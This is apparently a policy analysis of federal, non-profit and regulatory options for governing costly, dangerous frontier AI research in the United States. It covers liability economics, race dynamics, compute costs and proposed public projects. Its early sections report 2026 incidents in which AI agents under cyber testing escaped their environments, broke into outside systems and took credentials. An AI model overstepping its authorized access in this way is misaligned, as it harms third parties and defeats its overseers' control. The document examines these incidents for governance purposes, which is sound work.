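# Federal, non-profit and regulatory options for governing dangerous and expensive AI research in the United States

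## Why might the market handle dangerous AI research badly?

Frontier AI research is the design, training and testing of AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In the United States, private companies do most of this work and largely decide for themselves how much risk to run. Some of it could cause large-scale harm, and it costs more than most institutions can pay. Three proposals would change this. The federal government could sponsor the research. Universities or non-profit bodies could carry it out in place of companies. Or Congress could leave the work with companies and create a strong regulator, modeled on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of the airwaves.

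The usual argument for federal, non-profit or regulatory governance of AI research starts from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to an activity. A company that tests a dangerous model keeps the profit if the work turns out well, but strangers may bear much of the loss if it does not. Governments can apply ex ante controls, such as licenses or bans, before an activity starts, or ex post controls, usually fines or lawsuits, after a breach or a harm. Much of the disagreement over AI research is about which kind of control suits a danger that nobody can yet measure well.

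### Harm before anything is on sale

An AI model can endanger people while it is still being tested, when it has no buyers and may never have any. Most thinking about dangerous products assumes a buyer. When a carmaker sells cars with faulty brakes, drivers find out, stop buying and sue, so the carmaker has reason to fix the brakes before that happens. No customer can refuse a model under test, and the people it endangers may not know that the test is going on.

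Two disclosures in July 2026 illustrate this distinction. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps without a person directing each one. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release drove most of the activity. The agents obtained some private data and credentials, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

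The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents reached five datasets of customer content. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed some of its training runs. In its technical report, summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

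Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, the earliest in April. In one case they reached a database with several hundred rows of live company data. In another, harmful software that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that left test machines connected to the internet without either firm knowing. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem.

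None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and six runs in 141,006 is a low rate. They are weak evidence about the chance of a far larger accident, but they do show that companies harmed outsiders in the course of research, through models in testing rather than through anything those outsiders had bought. At Anthropic, nobody found out for about three months, and customers and courts cannot penalize a lapse that nobody has noticed.

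### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the economic argument. A research project would earn its developer $10 billion and bring other people benefits worth $20 billion, but it has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is $50 billion. The expected net loss to society, including the developer, is therefore $20 billion (10 + 20 − 50), so society would be better off without the project.

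The developer's calculation is different because a court can take no more than the developer's assets and insurance, however large the harm. Suppose these total $500 billion. The developer's expected loss is then 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Subtracting this from its earnings leaves an expected gain of $5 billion, so it goes ahead. Economists call such a developer judgment-proof because it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, so liability does not fully deter it. Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm could exceed what it can pay.

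The same gap distorts decisions about care. Let a precaution cost the developer $3 billion and halve the chance of the accident.

| Choice (invented numbers) | Developer expects | Society expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No project | $0 | $0 |
| Project without the precaution | +$5 billion | −$20 billion |
| Project with the precaution | +$4.5 billion | +$2 billion |

The precaution would turn a bad project into a good one, but the developer still does better by skipping it. The developer would pay the full $3 billion cost and save only $2.5 billion in expected liability.

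Unlimited liability would not fully solve this problem, because it would also stop some projects that benefit society. In the earlier example without the precaution, society gains from the project as long as the accident risk is below 0.6%. With liability limited to $500 billion, the developer would go ahead at any risk up to 2%, even when the expected harm outweighs the benefit. If it had to pay for all the harm but still earned only $10 billion, it would refuse at any risk above 0.2%, so society would lose the benefit of projects with risks between 0.2% and 0.6%. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue more generally in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that inventors innovate too little when liability is too strong, because they capture only part of a breakthrough's value.

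A developer that is too optimistic about the risk can do the same damage as one that lacks the money to pay for an accident. If it puts the chance of the accident at 0.1% instead of 1%, it expects to pay only $5 billion even if it is liable for the full $5 trillion, and it goes ahead just as the judgment-proof developer does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a single developer over two periods that is more optimistic than society about harm to outsiders. In this model, charging the developer for whatever damage occurs does not align its choices with society's interest. Charging it in advance for expected damage can work for the final release but may lead to too much testing beforehand. The paper proposes approval in two stages. The regulator first either clears the system for release or orders a trial of a certain size. If it orders a trial,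 it then uses the results to decide whether to permit full release or withdraw the system.

The developer's optimism is an assumption of the model, though a plausible one. A bigger problem here is that harm to outsiders in the model grows with the number of users, so a test with no users does no harm. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in July 2026. To cover the research stage, a regulator would need an earlier checkpoint than the ones Guerreiro and colleagues propose.

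How far real developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. The largest developers can pay for many liabilities, as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* notes, but insurance adds little for the biggest accidents. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, and the head of one specialist AI insurer says that cover in the billions does not exist. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. This is decent evidence that real developers face a limit like the one in the example. It is not a forecast of a catastrophe, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons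 to list every risk they can think of.

### How competition can weaken care

A developer might take care anyway, out of conscience or to protect its reputation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how competition can erode this care. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

They argue that being careful takes money and, more importantly, time. Suppose several firms are building a similar system, and each would rather finish first than second, and second than third. If one firm cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut too. Once all of them have done so, their expected places are roughly what they were at the start, but every system is riskier. Each firm would have preferred that everyone stay careful, but none wants to be careful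 alone. Economists call this a collective action problem. In the extreme, firms keep cutting until winning is barely worth the risk even to the winner.

A price war has the same structure as a race to the bottom on safety, but it benefits consumers. A race on safety creates an externality, because the losses fall partly on people outside the race, who get no cheaper product in return. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the losses from a failure, which raises the minimum level of safety for all of them at once.

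The argument depends on a real advantage in being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. Firms that come later can often copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes, and some research on other industries finds that this matters more than an early start. Askell and colleagues present the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction. They also don't believe that companies care only about profit, and they warn that treating companies as if they did can be self-fulfilling.

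Recent conduct fits more than one reading. By the end of November 2026 Anthropic had delayed training its next model, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, so competition has not made restraint impossible. The company also asked for mandatory checks on AI. A firm that wants to be careful, but not while its rivals press on, would ask for exactly that. (So might a large firm that expects smaller rivals to find the checks harder to meet.)

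### Research that rivals can copy

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its producer cannot easily withhold from anyone. A published method for keeping models contained during tests would be one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million. Together they would gain $200 million, so the work is worth doing. But no developer would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do so. The public would also be safer but would pay nothing for that benefit, which widens the gap between what the work is worth and what developers would spend on it.

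Bryan and Teodoridis describe the same pattern in research generally, where the pioneer pays a fixed cost and others then copy or build on the result for less. They list safety among the subjects that may be easier to encourage outside the private sector, which is a point in favor of the university and non-profit option. A company that keeps a safety method secret recovers more of the cost, but its rivals carry on without the method, and their accidents still hurt outsiders.

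Firms have a commercial reason to do some safety work. A firm that wants to sell a better coding assistant has to build a model that does what programmers ask, and Bryan and Teodoridis expect some progress in controlling AI to come as a by-product of this competition. The work most likely to be neglected protects third parties but gives customers no reason to pay more. Containment during testing seems to be an example.

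### The case for leaving it to the market

The case against restrictions starts from the idea that inventors capture only part of what their work is worth. If so, companies probably do too little useful research already, and restrictions would make that worse. In the worked example, other people received $20 billion in benefits. A ban on a safer version of the project would deprive them of those benefits without their knowing it.

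Regulators also have to act on poor information. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, which dominated the debate three years later. Their historical example is nuclear power, where engineers were exploring dozens of reactor types in the 1950s. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the world ended up with light water reactors, which even then did not look like the best design for safety or efficiency. Limiting the size of AI models could be a similar mistake if larger models turn out to be easier to understand and control. Bryan and Teodoridis read the economic theory as favoring liability after harm occurs over bans in advance under this kind of uncertainty. They would reserve advance restrictions for harms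 that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They were writing in September 2024, and since July 2026 an escape from a test environment seems to meet all three conditions.

Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. One that expects to deal with the same customers for years will not want to lose their trust. Insurers can reward care directly, and Hindustan Times reports that they often test an AI system in simulation before they write a policy, which amounts to an outside audit. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* argues that most AI accidents could be severe without being catastrophic, and so potentially insurable. It also cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies by mid-2026, so for now many insurers are avoiding a risk they might instead be pricing.

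Liability for AI research is now before a court. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company's testing was a public nuisance and that it had misled people about safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to change how the company works and to take any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Although no court has ruled, the case shows that ex post control need not wait for a product to go on sale.

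It also shows how much that control depends on circumstances. The company that suffered the breach did not sue, and its chief executive instead asked for $100 million worth of computing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The state's wider case relies on OpenAI's own admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, that figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Unless a court finds thousands of violations, an order to change practices or surrender profits would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

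Bryan and Teodoridis ask anyone who wants regulation to name the market failure and explain why market incentives make it worse. For dangerous research, that means showing that the possible harm exceeds what developers and their insurers could pay, or that it would happen too fast for a court to undo. Advocates of regulation must also show that a public body would judge the risk better than the companies do, which is the hardest part because Askell and colleagues expect regulators to be short of information too. Those who would rely on the market must show that customers, insurers and courts can see what happens inside a laboratory before a large accident, that the penalties are big enough to change decisions there, and that the benefits lost through restriction would outweigh the remaining risk. Lawsuits may well be enough for harms the size of the July breach, but whatever the California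 court decides, they cannot be enough for an accident that would cost more than any developer could pay. The dispute over such accidents depends on how likely they are, which nobody has measured.

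## What does frontier AI research cost, and who can pay?

AI research is easier to oversee when only a few companies do it, and people usually expect there to be few because the work is so expensive. Published cost figures range from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, mostly because they measure different things.

### Four costs that people confuse

A company makes an AI model by running data through it on thousands of chips while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The final training run produces the model the company releases. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At that rate, the highest cost roughly doubled every year. The estimates come from Epoch AI, a research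 institute that tracks AI spending. Its earlier study of 45 frontier models found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Developers rarely disclose these costs, so the true maximum could be higher.

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. That leaves about $4.5 billion for experiments and other research. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. No comparable split for an American developer in 2026 appears to be public. The nearest figure is Epoch AI's estimate that training made up $4.1 billion of Anthropic's total spending of about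 $9.7 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's own projections.

Building an AI data center costs far more than using one for a few months. A typical one that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If everything in it wears out after five years, a developer that uses the whole site for 100 days uses up about $2.1 billion of its value and $0.25 billion in running costs, which together equal 6% of the up-front cost. A developer that rents the site does not have to raise the $38 billion.

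Staff costs are the hardest to estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts research staff alongside hardware and energy, but it is more than two years old. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, gives newer figures for part of these costs. Stock awards to staff cost the company $1.2 billion in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The $26.8 billion in the headline is for awards that the company had not yet recorded in its accounts, and it will record most of that amount over about two years. That suggests stock awards will cost more than $10 billion a year for all employees, not only researchers.

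| Cost | Best recent estimate | What is not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the costliest, up to July 2026 | Most developers' own figures |
| Experiments and other research computing | About $4.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 | An American developer's split for 2026 |
| Data center | $38 billion to build one gigawatt, then $0.9 billion a year | How much of its time goes to research |
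| Staff | $2.2 billion in stock awards at Anthropic, first half of 2026 | The share that pays for research |

These rows overlap, so adding them together would count the same chips two or three times. For example, Amazon builds a data center, Anthropic rents it, and Anthropic then divides the rent among experiments, final training runs and serving customers.

### Company spending beside public science

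Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pay for many of these data centers. After their first-quarter results, they together planned about $725 billion of capital spending (buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) in 2026. That total had hardly changed by October, when their guidance added up to between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave about $8.75 billion to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities. It gave about $8.4 billion to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds ten national laboratories. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly, spends roughly 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year, or less than $2 billion.

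The Congressional Research Service estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion and the Apollo moon program about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by about half since then, making those costs roughly $33 billion and $147 billion today. The table divides two private figures by each public one. The second private figure is the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

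| Public program | Cost | Four companies' $725 billion ÷ cost | OpenAI's $50 billion ÷ cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF, one year | $8.75 billion | 83 | 5.7 |
| Office of Science, one year | $8.4 billion | 86 | 6.0 |
| CERN, one year | Under $2 billion | Over 360 | Over 25 |
| Manhattan Project, total | $33 billion | 22 | 1.5 |
| Apollo, total | $147 billion | 4.9 | 0.3 |

Estimates of Apollo's cost depend heavily on what they include and which price index they use. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts it at about $257 billion in 2020 dollars. Even so, the four companies plan to spend about twice as much in one year as Apollo cost in more than a decade.

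These ratios exaggerate the gap in research spending, because company capital spending also pays for chips to serve customers, ordinary cloud services and, at Amazon, warehouses. Some of it goes to data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. OpenAI's $50 billion is a closer measure of research spending, but it also includes the cost of serving users.

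The fairest comparison is probably with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. One company spent the equivalent of 57% of NSF's budget on one field, and that spending has very likely grown a lot since.

A public body could therefore afford a final training run, since a $500 million run would take about 6% of NSF's budget. But matching OpenAI's whole computing bill for 2026 would take nearly three times the combined budgets of NSF and the Office of Science.

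### Who pays, and what they want back

The big cloud companies used to pay for construction with cash from their businesses, but most no longer can. Together with Oracle, they spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. That was $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending without drawing on reserves or raising new money. The same five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

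Developers rely even more on outside money. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, turned to investors years ago. Anthropic raised $141.1 billion between its founding and the publication of its prospectus, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In November 2026 it raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The chipmaker Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of the shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

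Some of Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036 and Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 for computing power. Critics call such arrangements circular because the money invested returns to the investors as rent. Lenders are also involved. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic.

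Lenders want interest, cloud companies want rent and a product to resell, and shareholders want growth, much of which they have already paid for. The IPO price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. A 10% annual return on that would be $150 billion, but the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it made a small operating loss. Anthropic pointed investors to a market of about $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025.

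Anthropic's computing commitments matter for safety because many of the payments fall due whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion in total. If the company paused its research, it would owe the same amount, but the growth meant to cover it might slow unless the company could use the idle chips to serve customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt a company in this position.

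After the IPO, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's finances and legal form give some reason to believe him. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It is also a public benefit corporation, which, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. But Amodei made the promise in the week of a record share sale, and it has not yet been tested in a bad year.

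Investors, rather than regulators, could cause a bad year. PYMNTS reports that 52% of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one big cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The IPO three months later supports that view.

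### Does expense keep dangerous work in a few hands?

So far, cost has limited the number of laboratories at the frontier. Epoch AI counted five at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025. Working slightly behind the frontier is much cheaper. In a recent twelve-month period, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 3% and 4% of what OpenAI spent on it in 2024.

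Followers save money partly because leaders have already found what works. They can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu reason that a company that skips the leaders' failed experiments should spend a larger share of its computing budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive. Smaller laboratories also invent cheaper methods of their own, though Epoch AI notes that richer ones can better afford to test whether a method still works at scale.

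The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability also falls quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $400 million now would cost $50 million in two years and about $6 million in four, even if chips got no cheaper. Their range for the halving time was about five to 14 months, and the trend may not have held since 2023. The price of using a model seems to fall even faster. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of getting a given score on a test fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test.

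Open-weight models weaken the limit further. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the models without paying to train them. In October 2025 Luke Emberson, an Epoch AI researcher, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. Models that run on a personal computer take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI still expected any frontier capability to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Both figures rest on test scores, which may overstate open models' abilities because developers can tune models for well-known tests. The practical lag could well be longer, and neither estimate is specific to dangerous abilities.

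Some dangerous research doesn't require training a new model. The tests that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 required capable models, software tools and an internet connection. A group that downloads a good enough open-weight model could run similar tests for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make. High costs therefore limit who can first create a new danger much more than they limit who can reproduce it a year or two later.

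### Which kinds of oversight need few developers?

A regulator could place inspectors in five laboratories but not in five thousand. Licenses for large training runs and agreements among developers to slow down also depend on there being few developers. A federal project meant to replace private frontier research would depend on this even more, because the government would have to keep everyone else from doing the same work. All of these measures could still be worthwhile at the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first. They would give software companies time, perhaps a year, to repair weaknesses before many more people had the same tools.

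A legal threshold that counts only the computing power used in the final training run misses the experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Developers could also escape the rule as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to match a given model keeps halving every eight months, then in two years a developer could match a model that just meets today's threshold with an eighth of the computing. Congress or a regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in more developers until close inspection became impractical. Banning the release of weights would slow the spread of models from American companies, but not from Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models.

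Lawsuits, duties to report accidents and better security at likely targets don't depend on there being only a few developers. But lawsuits become less effective as research gets cheaper. OpenAI could pay the damages from a breach like the one in July, but a group that spent a few million dollars on a copied model might be unable to pay even for an accident of that size.

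## How would a federal AI research project work?

A federal AI project could range from a small university grant to the purchase of a whole company. The table lists four forms, ordered by how much control each gives the government.

| Form | Who owns the model | Who employs the researchers | Who may stop the work | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant to outside researchers | The recipient | The recipient | The recipient, though the agency can stop paying | Taxpayers, sometimes with the recipient |
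| Purchase contract with a company | Usually the company | The company | The company, though the government can cancel its order | Taxpayers for what the government buys, investors for the rest |
| Public-private partnership | Depends on the agreement | Mostly the companies | Depends on the agreement | Government and companies |
| Government-owned laboratory or nationalized developer | The government | The government or a contractor | The government | Taxpayers |

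An agency that gives grants chooses among proposals and then mostly leaves the researchers alone. Federal rules generally let recipients keep the rights to the inventions and software they produce, while the government gets a free license to use them. If the work starts to look dangerous, the agency can withdraw its money, but a recipient with other funds can carry on.

A purchase contract gives the government more say over what it receives, because it can write tests and security rules into the order, but little say over the company's other work. In June 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed others of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The full $200 million is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, so the threat of losing the contract would hardly make the company drop a training run.

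A partnership can divide control in different ways, so the partners have to agree on who owns the model weights and who can halt a training run. A company that provides most of the money and staff will bargain from a strong position.

Government ownership is the only one of the four forms that lets officials stop the work on their own authority. Researchers would not have to become civil servants, though. The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, but universities, companies and other contractors run 16 of them and employ the staff.

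Buying an existing developer would be quicker than building one. However, Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The Senate's entire defense bill for fiscal year 2027 is smaller, at nearly $1.1 trillion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Taking a company without paying would violate the Constitution's requirement of just compensation, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

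In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls nationalization very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges and the government's lack of recent practice. Partial ownership looks more plausible now than it did when he wrote. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. But a similar minority stake in an AI company would not let officials halt a training run.

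### Safer AI or faster AI?

Several proposals borrow the name of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some would use public money to make AI safer, and others to develop it before China does.

McGinnis (2010), a law professor, made the earliest proposal, a modest one, in *Accelerating AI*. He asked the government to pay civilian researchers to develop "friendly" AI, meaning roughly AI that neither harms people nor limits their freedom. He thought a ban would fail because governments would not give up the military advantages of AI and could not easily stop individuals from doing the research. Grants would give American researchers a reason to work on safe designs, and friendly AI might then help prevent dangerous AI. He later repeated the call for grants in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

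His point about individuals no longer holds at the frontier, where the work takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, but it still holds for people who copy a model a year or two later. The larger weakness is that paying one group to work safely does not stop other groups from doing dangerous research.

The economist Samuel Hammond proposed much more government control in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel the leading developers to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. It would also build air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. Outside scientists would get access to large models, and agencies could train their own there.

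Hammond sorts research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work, including almost all existing products, as before. For medium-risk work, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep their model weights private. They could do the riskiest work, including the largest training runs, only in data centers owned and controlled by the government, though they would still employ the researchers.

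The accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 suggest that the air gap is a good idea. It would have kept their models off the internet, as long as someone had verified that the systems were actually disconnected.

Hammond thought several billion dollars would let the government train models far beyond what companies could afford and study their dangers years early. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, so a public project would now need tens of billions a year just to keep up. Training the most powerful models first in order to study them may also create the dangers the project is looking for. Hammond accepts this risk because he would rather discover those dangers under controlled conditions than wait for a company to do so.

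In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its leading recommendation a Manhattan Project-style program for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give their supplies the highest defense priority. The plan resembled a large purchasing program more than a government laboratory. It set no safety conditions.

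Belfield tries to serve both aims by proposing a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the companies carry out frontier training together. American security agencies would guard the computers, which would be in the United States. Governments would probably borrow their share of the cost, which he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars or even trillions. Companies would also contribute, but they could still profit, because he thinks they would otherwise resist or sue.

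According to Belfield, this partnership would be safer than a purely national project because its lead would be so clear that it could take its time, and because one leader would find it hard to do something reckless in secret while having to keep allies and companies informed. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, who would be free to leave. That is a weak check on a president who is willing to let them go. Belfield doubts that the plan is as feasible as leaving the work with companies.

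In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the government should not depend on a handful of contractors for a technology this important. They want it to build its own computing capacity and models with its own staff, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat as it regulates utilities. The public system would give the government expertise and a fallback, but private developers would continue to operate, so it would not by itself stop them from doing dangerous work.

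The difference between a safety project and a race matters most when a test reveals a danger. The director of a safety project has done the job by finding the danger and stopping, but a director in a race has a reason to explain the result away, because stopping means falling behind. A safety project also needs some power over work done outside it, as Hammond saw.

### What the government pays for now

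The largest civilian program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and which the Department of Energy leads. It uses AI to speed up other sciences and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It does not aim to make frontier AI safe or to build the most capable general model first.

Most of the work so far consists of grants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million* puts the total at $434 million, about the price of one very expensive final training run. Twelve projects share $159 million over three years, and most of the others last nine months. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, government laboratories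 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*.

ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes one project that will build a computer simulation of a fusion device and another that will help run particle accelerators. Such work may be valuable, but it gives the government no control over frontier developers.

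The mission also has features of a partnership. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 70 organizations have joined its consortium.

The largest computer the department has announced for its laboratories is Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois in partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. According to an October 2025 announcement, it is planned to have 100,000 Nvidia chips. A machine of that size would draw roughly 0.2 gigawatts, a fifth of the power of the one-gigawatt data centers that companies now build.

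The mission's budget for fiscal year 2027 is unsettled. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum computing office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The Senate's draft caps funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million. Lawmakers do not seem to oppose the mission itself. House appropriators strongly support its goals, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

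Part of the disagreement is probably about where the money would come from. The Department of Energy's budget request would cut its Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion. But the request for all the programs under Darío Gil, the senior official who oversees that office, rises by $116 million, according to the House Science Committee. New spending on AI would therefore roughly replace spending on other research. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports cuts in most scientific fields. Gil denies that his office is diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

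The Pentagon has asked for far more, with $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 request. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 1.2 gigawatts. According to *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, a report on the budget documents by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, $29.5 billion would buy supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion would build or upgrade data centers and $4.2 billion would pay for related equipment. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official describing the aim as "strategic advantage". That is a competitive aim, but owning the computers would also give the government a secure place to test dangerous models.

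The Army is trying a cheaper route. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army asked industry for ideas, received 200 proposals, and is going ahead with data centers. Private firms would finance, own and run the centers on Army land under 50-year leases and pay the Army in computing power, according to *AI Fortresses Rising Inside U.S. Bases* (Conservative Free Press). That outlet is partisan, so the terms need confirmation. If they are right, the Army would get computing power without an upfront bill but would not own the machines.

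### Building for years on yearly money

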